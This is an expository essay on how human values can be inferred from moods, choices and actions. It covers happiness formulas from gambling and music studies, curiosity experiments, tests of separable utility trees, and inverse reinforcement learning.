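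The formula has the same ambiguity as the two rules for Ruth's concert ratings. With the Belgian weights, a gamble contributes 0.06 × EV + 0.15 × (outcome − EV), which equals 0.15 × outcome − 0.09 × EV. On the first reading, players enjoy pleasant surprises, and on the second, they enjoy money but high hopes make them less happy. Rutledge and colleagues also ran a version in which half the gambles ended without showing the player the outcome, although the money still counted. Players were happier after choosing a gamble with better prospects even when they never learned the result, so high hopes do not simply make people less happy. But a player who cannot see the outcome may imagine an average one. The second reading then gives 0.15 × EV − 0.09 × EV, or 0.06 × EV, the same as the first.

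It is also unclear which expectations matter. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed each car's prize, a random number of points, but players had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. They considered both when betting. When a larger prize made the less likely winner the better bet, they picked it 61 per cent of the time if the odds were stable and 76 per cent if the odds kept changing. Their moods were much less sensitive to the size of the prize. With stable odds, errors in predicting whether the car would win explained 50 per cent of the variation in happiness, while errors in predicting the number of points explained 38 per cent.

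Blain and Rutledge conclude that mood follows what is useful for learning, since players could learn nothing about the cars from the size of a prize. But their results could also be explained more simply, by people liking to win. A rule that counted only recent wins and losses explained 57 per cent of the variation in mood with stable odds and 63 per cent with changing odds, while their best formula explained 58 and 62 per cent. The players also learned about three times as fast when the odds kept changing, but their moods still reflected about the same number of past races, which is odd if mood is closely tied to learning.

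### Why a chord is pleasant

Unlike gamblers who are shown the odds on a screen, music listeners must have learned what usually comes next. *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019) used a machine-learning model to estimate listeners' expectations for 80,000 chords in American pop hits. Surprise is how improbable a chord turns out to be, which information theory measures as −log₂ p, where p is the chord's probability. Uncertainty is how open the continuation seems before the chord sounds, measured as the average surprise over all the chords that might come.

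The table shows one chord in four invented contexts. In the first two, the listener gives one chord a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. In the last two, one chord has a probability of 0.3 and fourteen others have 0.05 each. The last column gives the pattern the researchers found in people's ratings.

| What the listener expects | Probability of this chord | Uncertainty before | Surprise after | Pleasure |
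|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly another chord | 0.01 | 0.8 bits | 6.6 bits | High |
| Almost certainly this chord | 0.90 | 0.8 bits | 0.2 bits | Lower |
| Many possible, this one likeliest | 0.30 | 3.5 bits | 1.7 bits | High |
| Many possible, another likeliest | 0.05 | 3.5 bits | 4.3 bits | Lower |

The notes are the same in every row, so a score for the chord alone could not produce this pattern. A score for surprise alone would not work either, because more surprise means more pleasure when the listener is confident and less when the listener is unsure. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* describes the ratings as a saddle-shaped surface, with two high corners and a dip between them. This may explain why surprising moments in three pieces of music could make listening either more or less pleasant in *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with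 music-induced pleasantness*.

Researchers have also found this pattern outside pop harmony. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* reports that one group found it for melodies and an independent group then found it for chords. The melody studies were small, with 43 listeners in the first and 27 in the second.

One weakness is that the expectations come from a model, not from the listeners. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) compared four such models with people's own ratings of how expected and how pleasant they found over 1,000 chords. Some models predicted the next chord from the sound just before it, and others from long-term knowledge of musical structure. Both kinds of expectation independently influenced both ratings. A chord can therefore surprise a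 listener both by clashing with the last few sounds and by breaking a rule the listener took years to absorb.

### What people choose to learn

A hedonist like Crisp could accept everything so far by counting surprise, like novelty, as a cause of pleasure. Experiments on curiosity are harder to explain this way because they record what people choose rather than how much they enjoy it.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, showed 382 people four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer, and in the hardest learnable family, a combination of two features did. The fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. After some compulsory practice, people chose which family to work on for 250 rounds.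 They all received one dollar, however well they guessed.

The researchers modelled these choices with a short utility function:

utility of a family = w₁ × share correct + w₂ × learning progress

Both quantities come from a person's last 15 guesses about that family. Learning progress is the share correct in the later guesses minus the share correct in the earlier ones. Someone who got four of the first seven right and then seven of the next eight has a progress score of 0.88 − 0.57, or about 0.3. Progress is zero for a family the person has mastered, and about zero for the random one, where about half the guesses are right throughout. Someone who seeks progress will therefore leave a task after mastering it, much as a bored person would, and will not waste time on a hopeless one. A person who simply likes difficult tasks could keep working on the random family without learning anything.

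The two-term model fitted best for 71 per cent of those told to prepare for a test and 74 per cent of those told to do as they pleased. Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those drawn mainly to low scores. People evidently notice their progress, but they differ in whether they seek more of it. The weights do not support the conclusion that most people like making progress. Among people free to do as they pleased, the average weight on progress was only 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so many must have had negative weights and tended to leave families where they were improving. This group also spent a third of its time on the easiest family.

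Some progress doesn't show up in a score. A person trying every combination on a lock fails until the last attempt, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to try. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 conference paper, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues tested whether people take this hidden progress into account. They had 175 undergraduates choose which of six potions to learn to brew. Their measure was the share of possible recipes a student had not yet tried, which dropped to zero once the student found the right one. After six failed recipes out of 24, for example, it was 0.75.

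A model that combined this measure with the student's success rate best fitted an estimated 63 per cent of the sample, compared with 12 per cent for a model that used visible progress. Many students stuck with one potion until they had solved it and then moved on to another. Habit could produce a similar pattern, but the result held when the researchers added a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The task was unusually favourable to hidden progress because every recipe was fixed and a single success was enough to learn it, which isn't true of most things that people spend years learning.

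Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose that learners instead track the size of the change in their performance regardless of direction, so that getting worse at something counts as much as getting better. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the competing versions of the theory. *The Curious U* also notes that the theory has no single agreed formula, so the claim that people value learning progress can currently mean several different things.

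### Novelty and the past

Novelty influences exploration separately from expected learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between several environments with partly predictable events. People stayed longer where they were learning more. When they moved, both how much they expected to learn in the new place and how unfamiliar it looked influenced their choice.

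A formal model of how people decide to try unfamiliar food spells out what liking novelty might involve. A shopper sees a yellow grape for the first time. She has a tree of categories in her head, in which grapes are a kind of fruit and fruit is a kind of food, and from the look of the thing she places it among the grapes. She can then guess its taste from the grapes she knows. To this the model can add a second term:

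worth of a food = worth of its expected taste + worth of its newness

The second term can be negative for people who dislike the unfamiliar, and it can depend on where in the tree the new branch starts. A person's first yellow grape is only a new variety, while their first durian, a large, foul-smelling fruit from Southeast Asia, may be a new kind of fruit. Suppose Ruth expects 6 from the taste of the grape and 2 from the taste of the durian, and that a new kind of fruit is worth 5 to her and a new variety nothing. Today she picks the durian, by 7 to 6. Next week she picks the grape, by 6 to 2, because the durian is no longer new to her, though it tastes the same.

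The newness term is a proposal that no data yet support, and choices alone may be a poor way to test it. Ten and colleagues tried adding familiarity to their model, and their other two terms still mattered. But they left familiarity out of the main analysis because a monster family became familiar only by being chosen. If someone keeps choosing the same family, saying that they like what is familiar only restates that they keep choosing it.

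### Remembered pain

People also judge episodes after they are over. According to the peak–end rule, associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, how they remember an episode depends mostly on its most intense moment and its last one. Rutledge and colleagues mention a finding this would explain, that patients remember a painful medical procedure as less unpleasant if it goes on longer but ends with a less painful period.

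If one procedure causes pain of 2, 5 and 8 in successive minutes, and a longer one causes 2, 5, 8, 4 and 2, the total rises from 15 to 21. If memory averages the peak and the end, the remembered pain falls from 8 to 5. A plain average over the minutes also falls, from 5 to 4.2, as it did in the stories about terrible lives with milder years added. The two rules give different results when the same minutes occur in a different order. Pain of 8, 5 and 2 has the same average as pain of 2, 5 and 8, but under the peak–end rule patients will remember it as much milder.

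The gambling formula also gives extra weight to recent events, but it describes how people feel at the time, not how they remember feeling. It gives no extra weight to peaks, and Rutledge and colleagues attribute this to the prizes all being similar in size. A patient who would rather repeat the longer procedure may care about how an episode ends, or she may have forgotten how much it hurt. Her rating afterwards would be the same in either case.

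### From enjoyment to value

Happiness ratings do not seem to be utilities. The gamblers who turned £20 into £28.51 rated themselves no happier for it, but they would presumably mind giving the money back. The people betting on cars chose partly by the size of the prize and then hardly reacted to it. Rutledge and colleagues conclude from their formula that news of a one-hour flight delay should leave the average passenger happier overall if the airline has first announced an even chance of a six-hour delay. Few passengers would want an airline to do this, which suggests that they care about something the ratings don't measure.

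However, a person's ratings can reveal something about what they will choose, even though they leave out much of what people want from money. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment in which unequal rewards made people less happy on average, whether they got more or less than their partner. How strongly each kind of inequality affected a person's mood predicted how generously that person shared money in a separate game. Curiosity ratings may also leave out things that matter to choice. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people are just as curious about an answer when they expect it to take more effort, though they would surely consider the effort when deciding whether to pursue it.

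The relations in these experiments might also be means to other ends. *The pursuit of happiness* found that rewarding simulated agents partly for beating expectations made them learn faster in many environments. Evolution could have given people a taste for pleasant surprises because it helps them learn, but as with friendship, they could still value the surprises for their own sake.

Extending the results to whole lives is riskier. Wang and colleagues note that moods can last for weeks, while laboratory tasks track them for minutes. With the original average γ of 0.61, a win ten trials ago has less than 1 per cent of its initial effect. Blain and Rutledge cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study in which students' emotions depended on how their exam results compared with their predictions, but findings about exams may not extend to something as long as a career.

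Even if the formula held for decades, it would not produce a preference for lives that improve. Each win adds about 2.6 times its immediate effect (1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + …) to the total happiness of a session, regardless of when it comes, except in the last few trials. Moving the good trials to the end makes the player happier at the finish but barely changes the total, or even lowers it. If people want their lives to get better, as Velleman thought, the formula would need a separate term for that preference.

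These formulas are short. The gambling formula needs five numbers per person, the monster model needs three, and the pattern in musical pleasure can be described with two quantities. This is some evidence that the higher-order part of human value consists of a few simple terms. But the terms are simple only because the expectations are worked out separately. A short rule for how much Ruth enjoys surprise is useless unless we also know what she expected to hear. Working out the expectations takes a line of arithmetic in the gambling game, since both prizes are on the screen. For pop music it took a model trained on songs, and for the durian it takes a whole tree of foods.

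## What choices can reveal about how values are grouped

Economists study what people buy to learn how their values are structured. Grouping matters to them because nobody can study all of a household's decisions at once. A researcher who analyses only supermarket receipts assumes that rent, holidays and savings don't affect how a shopper trades off bread against cheese. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, observes that every empirical study of consumption relies on some such assumption, and that economists hardly ever test it.

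### Utility trees

Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, considered a utility function with branches:

U = U[V₁(amounts of each food), V₂(amounts of each kind of clothing), …]

Each V is a branch utility, a single number that stands for everything in its branch, and the outer U is the aggregator that combines these numbers. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) quotes Strotz's description of how such a person shops. She first divides her income among the branches, then spends each allotment as well as she can, "with no further references to purchases in other branches".

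A branch has to be a separable group. The economists Wassily Leontief and Masazo Sono independently worked out what this means for rates of exchange. If goods i and j are in the group and good k is outside it, then

∂/∂xₖ [(∂U/∂xᵢ) ÷ (∂U/∂xⱼ)] = 0

The expression in square brackets is the amount of j the person would give up for a little more of i, and the equation requires this amount to stay the same however much k she has. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example where it changes. A commuter would rather have a car than a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but would rather have the bicycle if she has none. Cars and bicycles are therefore not a separable group for her, even though both are vehicles.

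Now suppose Ruth buys wine, cheese and books for two weeks, and we want to know whether wine and cheese form a branch. A book always costs £10. Wine costs £5 a bottle and cheese £10 a piece in the first week, and the two prices swap in the second. Here are two ways she might shop:

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the tree | 4 wine, 2 cheese, no books | 2 wine, 4 cheese, 3 books |
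| Refutes the tree | 2 wine, 4 cheese, no books | 4 wine, 2 cheese, 3 books |

In the first row, Ruth spends £20 on wine and £20 on cheese each week, so she gets more of whichever is cheaper. A branch utility of wine × cheese would lead her to do this, whatever she spends on books.

In the second row, Ruth pays £50 for two bottles and four cheeses in the first week, when four bottles and two cheeses would have cost only £40. If wine and cheese had their own branch, it would have to rank the first combination higher. But in the second week she pays £50 for four bottles and two cheeses, when the other combination would have cost £40. The branch would have to rank each combination above the other, which is impossible, so her choices rule out this tree. She may still be rational, because she may like wine with a book. A utility function for all three goods can still fit her purchases, since the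 second week's whole basket would have cost £70 in the first week and she spent only £50.

### Overlapping groups

One group can pass the test when another that overlaps it fails. Suppose Ruth's utility is

U = wine × cheese + books

Suppose that how much cheese a person would give up for a bottle of wine depends only on how much wine and cheese she has. Wine and cheese then form a group. Cheese and books do not, because how many books she would give up for another piece of cheese depends on how much wine she has. With one bottle of wine she would give up one book, and with four bottles she would give up four.

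The economist Terence Gorman proved in 1968 that if two separable groups of goods overlap and neither contains the other, five other groups are also separable: the goods they share, all the goods in the two groups combined, the goods only in the first, the goods only in the second, and the goods in exactly one of them. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) states the theorem and extends it to gambles.

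If wine and cheese were a group and cheese and books were another, the theorem would make every possible group of the three goods separable, including wine and books. Bergstrom explains a result by Gérard Debreu that completes the argument. When at least three goods matter to someone who has a utility function, every group is separable if and only if the function can take the form

U = v₁(wine) + v₂(cheese) + v₃(books)

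Overlapping separable groups thus reduce the hierarchy to a sum. In a hierarchy that is more than a sum, any two separable groups are either nested or have no members in common. If wine and cheese form a branch of such a hierarchy, Ruth's trade-offs between cheese and books must sometimes change with the amount of wine, and an observer can look for that change.

The theorem also casts doubt on many of the trees that decision analysts draw, because multiplying weights down the branches and adding up the results gives a plain sum. Someone could group the same terms differently and predict the same choices. Ruth may think of playing as part of music, but if her values simply add up, no one could tell that from her choices.

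Keeney mentions problems that form a grid, with a column for each period and a row for each feature, such as cost or pollution. One could lay out a life the same way, with a column for each year and rows for comfort, friendship and achievement. Suppose Ruth's trade-offs within any year do not depend on other years. Suppose also that her trade-offs between one year's friendship and another's do not depend on comfort or achievement, and the same holds for the other rows. Because every row overlaps every column, the worth of her life is then a sum over all the cells, and what happens in one cell cannot change the worth of another. Anyone who agrees with Velleman that a happy marriage can redeem earlier bad years must reject at least one of these assumptions.

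Some higher-order values are easier to detect this way than others. If Ruth's choice between Haydn and a premiere tonight depends on what she heard last night, tonight's music is not separable from last night's, and her taste for novelty shows in her choices. A taste for improvement may not be detectable this way. The rule that rated each concert at twice its pleasure minus the previous concert's adds up to a sum with a separate term for each evening, so every group of evenings is separable from the rest. But if, for example, a decline hurt her more than an equal improvement pleased her, her trade-offs between two evenings would depend on a third.

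These theorems also assume that any combination of goods inside a group can occur with any combination outside it. Wine and books meet this condition, but novelty and past experience do not, because nobody can make a familiar piece new to Ruth without changing her memories. The theorems therefore apply to the experiences themselves, and an observer has to infer novelty from how the values of those experiences interact.

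### Which aggregators choices can tell apart

Even someone who knew Ruth's complete ranking of evenings could not always tell how she combines her values, because different utility numbers can produce the same ranking. Suppose she multiplies her scores for music and company. An evening with scores of 4 and 4 gets 16, and one with scores of 8 and 1 gets 8. If she instead adds the base-2 logarithms of the scores, the evenings get 4 and 3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the two methods rank every pair of evenings the same way as long as no score is zero. Zero has no logarithm, and if she multiplies, a zero for music makes the evening worth zero however good the company is. Choices could therefore reveal whether someone thinks a life without enjoyment is worthless whatever else it contains.

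Gambles provide more information. Suppose one coin toss gives Ruth an evening with music and company both at 9 or both at 1, and another decides which of them is at 9 and which is at 1. If her utility is the sum of separate values for music and company, she will be indifferent, since each has an even chance of being at 9 in both tosses. If it is the product, the first toss has an expected utility of (81 + 1) ÷ 2 = 41 and the second only 9. However, a preference for the first toss might also mean that she adds the values and enjoys taking risks with the total.

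But no relabelling can turn a minimum into a sum. Suppose Ruth judges an evening by the lower of its scores for music and company. She is then indifferent between music 2 with company 2 and music 2 with company 5. If she were adding, raising company from 2 to 5 would therefore be worth nothing to her. She is also indifferent between music 2 with company 5 and music 5 with company 2, so raising music from 2 to 5 would be worth nothing either. Raising both should then be worth nothing, but she much prefers an evening with both at 5 to one with both at 2. These three comparisons are enough to show that she is not adding.

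Gorman's theorem also does not apply to the minimum. If company is at 9, Ruth prefers music at 6 to music at 5, but if company is at 3, she doesn't care. A change outside the group has turned her preference into indifference without reversing it. Segal and Sobel (2001) call this weaker property partial separability in *Min, Max, and Sum* and use it to describe the preferences that a minimum, a maximum, a sum or a combination of them can represent. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which overlapping groups are separable only in a weaker, non-strict sense and Gorman's theorem fails. Overlapping groups are therefore evidence for a sum only if improvements inside a group matter whatever happens outside it.

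These results bear on the earlier disagreement about how much value a future would lose if one component collapsed. Choices could show whether someone takes the minimum or the mean of the component scores, but they could not distinguish the mean from the geometric mean unless people first agreed on how to score the components. This is because the geometric mean of a set of scores ranks futures in the same order as the mean of their logarithms.

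Absolute priority is harder to recognize. Suppose Ruth puts safety before music and music before comfort, and considers a later good only to break a tie. Every group of these goods is separable, because her priorities within the group don't depend on anything outside it. *Homotheticity and Separability* (2023), a set of lecture notes, adds that such a ranking stays the same when all the quantities are multiplied by the same positive number. But Debreu showed that no utility function can represent this ranking if the goods vary continuously, so no sum can either. A utility function would have to give each level of safety its own separate interval of numbers, and each interval would contain at least one fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

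Choices may not distinguish absolute priority for safety from a very large weight on it, but they can rule out absolute priority. Suppose Ruth could always buy more safety and it was always useful. If safety had absolute priority for her, she would spend all her money on it, so buying even one concert ticket would show that it did not.

### Testing real purchases

A researcher sees only a limited number of purchases, not a complete ranking. Sydney Afriat proved that these purchases fit some utility function unless they contain a certain kind of cycle. For example, a shopper might buy basket A when she could have afforded B, buy B when she could have afforded C, and buy C when A would have cost less. No utility function can rank the baskets in a circle like this.

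Hal Varian extended this test to trees in 1983. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, in *Revealed Preference Tests for Weak Separability*, explain his conditions. For each shopping trip t, let yₜ be the quantities of the goods in the proposed branch and qₜ their prices. The researcher looks for a branch utility Sₜ and a positive number δₜ for every trip such that, for any two trips t and v,

Sₜ − Sᵥ ≤ δᵥ qᵥ · (yₜ − yᵥ)

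The researcher then replaces the whole branch with one imaginary good, whose quantity is Sₜ and whose price is 1/δₜ, and checks the purchases for cycles again. Nobody observes this good's quantity or price, so the researcher has to search for numbers that pass both tests. If such numbers exist, the purchases fit the tree.

*A test for weakly separable preferences* (Quah, 2014) shows that purchases can be free of cycles, both across whole baskets and within each branch, and still fit no tree. Quah's test looks for a ranking of the observed combinations in each branch, and a ranking of the whole baskets, that are all compatible with the purchases. It also works for trees with several layers, such as one in which each year's utility contains the utility of all later years. The search is finite, but even ten combinations have more than 3.6 million possible orders without ties.

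Echenique proves that the problem is NP-complete, as do Cherchye and colleagues, so no method is likely to be fast on every large data set. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists consider intractable. The proof by Cherchye and colleagues allows any number of goods, and Echenique's needs only nine.

Echenique's proof converts a logic puzzle into a record of a shopper's purchases. The puzzle has many statements that may be true or false, and clauses that each require at least one of three statements to have a certain truth value. For each statement, Echenique creates two combinations of goods, and the shopper's preference between them represents true or false. Separability makes this preference the same wherever the pair appears. He then arranges prices and purchases so that they form a cycle if all three parts of a clause fail. Finding a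 tree that fits the record therefore solves the puzzle. In principle, purchases could be consistent with a hierarchy that would take too long to find.

Small data sets can be tested for this kind of grouping. Cherchye and colleagues used eight quarters of spending on 15 kinds of goods by each of 1,585 Spanish households to test whether everything except food and drink formed a branch. The purchases of 91 per cent of the households fitted some utility function, and those of 54 per cent fitted a tree with this branch. No household's purchases fitted a stricter tree in which preferences among the branch's goods had to stay the same when all their quantities grew in proportion.

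However, a household that spent its money at random would often have passed too. Simulated random purchases fitted some utility function 89 per cent of the time and fitted the tree 52 per cent of the time. Real households did only about two percentage points better on each test. The measure of the tree's success has many high and many low scores, and Cherchye and colleagues suggest this may be because the tree suits one group of households well and another badly. But random shoppers would split in the same way, because the measure is positive for every household that passes and negative for every one that fails.

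Small errors in the records could also change many of the results. If recorded quantities typically differed from the truth by 0.3 per cent, such errors could explain 96 per cent of the households' failures and 37 per cent of their passes. When the researchers pooled households whose members were the same age, none of the pooled sets with 32 or more observations fitted the tree. This may mean only that people of the same age have different preferences, but it is a reason to be cautious about looking for a single hierarchy in choices from many people.

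Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, explain why the basic test is so easy to pass. For a cycle to occur, at least one basket has to be concentrated on goods that were relatively cheap on another trip. When there are many goods, almost all ways of spending the money spread it too evenly for this. They simulated ten trips with 24 goods and calculated what share of possible purchases would pass each test:

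| Claim about the shopper | Share of possible purchases that fit |
|---|---|
| Has some utility function | 99.96% |
| Has three branches of eight goods | At most 73% |
| Has six branches of four goods | At most 7% |
| Adds up six branches of four goods | 0.5% |

If people value many things, almost anything they do is consistent with their having some utility function. A detailed tree of values is consistent with far fewer choices, so choices that fit one are much stronger evidence for it.

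Other researchers assume a particular equation for demand and test whether its coefficients fit a tree. *Maintaining and Testing Separability in Demand Systems* did this with American data and found support for the usual groupings of food and meat. Such tests can use national statistics, but Cherchye and colleagues point out that a failed test may mean only that the equation was wrong.

With unlimited data, a researcher could identify the grouping. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) assumes that the researcher knows what someone would buy at every combination of prices and income. Apart from some special cases, two groups of goods are then separable exactly when price changes in one group always shift purchases in the other in the same proportions. Suppose the price of wine rises and Ruth, compensated for the extra cost, buys two more novels and one more book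 of poems. If food and books are separable, and a compensated rise in the price of cheese leads her to buy four more novels, it must also lead her to buy two more books of poems, because food prices can affect her choice of books only by changing her total spending on books.

### Inferring another person's preferences

People must guess one another's preferences from far fewer choices than this. *Learning Structured Preferences*, by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, studied whether people consider how goods work together when they make these guesses. Earlier models of how people infer goals from actions gave each goal a simple rank. But someone choosing between a bicycle frame and a pair of wheels probably wants a whole bicycle, so the better choice depends on what they already have.

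The researchers compared three rules for the utility of A units of one good and B units of another, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

substitutes: αA + (1 − α)B

complements: min(αA, (1 − α)B)

Cobb–Douglas: A^α × B^(1−α)

Substitutes can replace each other, like two brands of cherry soda, while complements are useful only in a fixed proportion, like frames and wheels. The Cobb–Douglas rule describes goods that work best in some proportion but are still useful in others.

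In one of their stories, John chose a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four on the beach and two on a cruise. A year later, he could have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on a cruise. With equal weights, the rules give these utilities:

| Days on the beach and cruise | Substitutes | Complements | Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (chosen) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
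| 4 and 2 (rejected) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 and 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

All three rules explain John's first choice, but they lead to different recommendations for the second. Bergen and colleagues asked 480 people to make such recommendations in 11 stories with varying quantities. The complements rule best matched their answers in three of the four stories about complements. In one of those three, its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.87, compared with 0.34 for the substitutes rule. The substitutes rule was best in all four stories about substitutes, but also in two of the three designed for Cobb–Douglas. People distinguished complements from other goods, but the experiment found no evidence that they distinguished substitutes from Cobb–Douglas goods.

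People may not have been calculating utilities. A simple rule of picking whichever option had more of the preferred good predicted their choices about as well as the substitutes rule, and copying the proportions of the first choice did about as well as the complements rule. However, the utility rules better predicted how strongly people favoured one option over the other.

The stories also told participants what the goods were, so anyone who knew about bicycles knew that frames need wheels. The researchers gave their model the right rule for each story and left it to infer only the weight. The participants were using a structure they already knew to predict choices, which is easier than recovering the structure from the choices. Bergen and colleagues suggest varying how goods work together in ways that participants could not know beforehand. In such an experiment, one choice like John's would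 not identify the rule, since all three rules explain it.

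## What actions can reveal about rewards and ends

John chose between complete holiday packages, so his choice at least showed which package he preferred. But most actions are steps towards something else, so someone who sees Ruth board a crowded tram has to work out whether she likes trams or is going somewhere.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is an attempt to make a computer infer a person's rewards from her actions. The researcher lists the states a person can be in, what she can do in each, and where each action is likely to lead. The data are her policy, meaning how often she takes each action in each state. A program then looks for a reward function that would lead a sensible person to behave this way. A reward function assigns a reward to every action in every state. The program discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0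 and 1, multiplying a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that the two developed nearly the same mathematics, including the exponential formula for noisy choices. These methods can be useful without settling what anyone wants for its own sake. For example, a route planner can suggest good routes without identifying why drivers prefer them. Rawat and Rust mention a model of 110 million Google Maps trips that improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

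### The tram or the concert

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every action the same reward, for example, fits whatever Ruth does, because none of her actions can be a mistake. Rawat and Rust give a less obvious example. Suppose Ruth takes the tram 73 per cent of the time and stays at home 27 per cent, and the reward for each action is the natural logarithm of its frequency, which is −0.31 for the tram and −1.31 for staying at home. With β at 1, the choice formula turns these rewards back into 73 and 27 per cent. Setting rewards this way in every state reproduces her whole policy but represents her as someone who never looks ahead.

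In 1999, Ng and two colleagues described a large family of alternatives, which they called reward shaping:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward, s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ assigns any number to each state. On a path from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each new state's term cancels at the next step, so if Φ is zero at the end of the path, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total discounted reward of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best path stays the best.

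Suppose γ is 0.9 and Ruth can either stay at home or board the tram for a fare that costs her 1. Once aboard, she can get off early, which ends her evening, or ride to the hall and listen to the concert. The original reward is 10 for the concert and 0 for the ride. Now let Φ be 10 at the hall and 0 everywhere else. The new reward is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 for the concert and 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for the ride.

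| | She wants the concert | She wants the ride |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for boarding | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for getting off early | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for riding to the hall | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for listening | 10 | 0 |
| Total worth of going, seen from home | −1 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |

In both columns, going out is worth 7.1 more than staying in, and riding on is worth 9 more than getting off. Ruth's best plan is therefore the same whether the ride is a means to the concert or all she wants. She also lapses with the same probability, because the choice formula depends only on these differences. So even unlimited data from one environment may not distinguish terminal from instrumental value.

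### What a change of circumstances adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large this ambiguity is for people who choose noisily. Whatever number is picked for the total worth of each state, exactly one reward function fits both those numbers and the observed policy. They explain this by counting. With three states and two actions in each, a reward function has six numbers. The policy provides only three, because the frequencies of the two actions in each state add up to one. This leaves three numbers free, one for each state.

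They also proved that a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If the rewards stay the same but actions lead to sufficiently different places, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. Suppose roadworks divert the tram to a depot. If Ruth wants the concert, boarding is now worth −1, so she should stay at home. If she gets 9 from the ride itself, boarding is still worth 7.1.

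This works because Cao and colleagues attach rewards to actions, wherever the actions lead. If Ruth instead gets the 9 from arriving at the hall, she too will stay at home when the tram goes to the depot. Cancelling the concert after she arrives would not distinguish her from someone who just wants to hear the music either. By the shaping formula, her reward for leaving the hall without hearing any music is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, which, discounted by one step, exactly cancels the 9. This version of Ruth enjoys arriving and is correspondingly disappointed if there is no concert, so she makes the same choices as the music lover. Ng and his colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, shaping never changes the best behaviour in any environment, provided γ stays the same.

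A change in patience could tell the two apart. Suppose a friend rings Ruth on the tram and offers her a drink, worth 7 to her, if she gets off now. With γ at 0.9 she rides on in either case, because 9 is more than 7. If γ fell to 0.5, the concert would be worth only 5 to her on the tram and she would get off, whereas someone who got 9 from arriving would stay on. Cao and colleagues prove that their result also holds for two agents who have the same rewards but sufficiently different discount factors. Deadlines are more practical, because nobody can adjust Ruth's patience at will and two people who differ only in patience are hard to find. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the way behaviour changes as a known deadline approaches also determines the rewards, because less future reward remains that could be mistaken for present reward.

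Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly what remains ambiguous when rewards can depend on where actions lead. Two reward functions produce the same noisy policy if they differ only by shaping and by how they divide an action's average reward among its possible results. Suppose Ruth buys a ticket that is equally likely to be for the stalls or the balcony. The stalls and balcony could be worth 6 and 4 to her, or 10 and 0, and the ticket would be worth 5 either way. If nine tickets in ten were for the balcony, the ticket would be worth 4.2 with the first pair of values and only 1 with the second.

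According to Skalse and Abate, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward function that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order. But if the new environment differs in even one state, a reward function that fitted the old data perfectly can be as wrong as their measure of error allows. One reason is that results which never occurred in the old environment could have any reward. If no tram ever went to the depot, the data are compatible with the depot having the highest reward of any destination. These are worst cases, though, and Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits.

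### Telling goals from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows how Ruth's rewards lead to her actions. Skalse and Abate also studied what happens when this assumption is wrong. If the researcher uses the noisy-choice formula with the wrong β, the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly. No other error about how people choose preserves the full ranking. To find just the best policy, it is enough that the action a person takes most often in each state is the best one.

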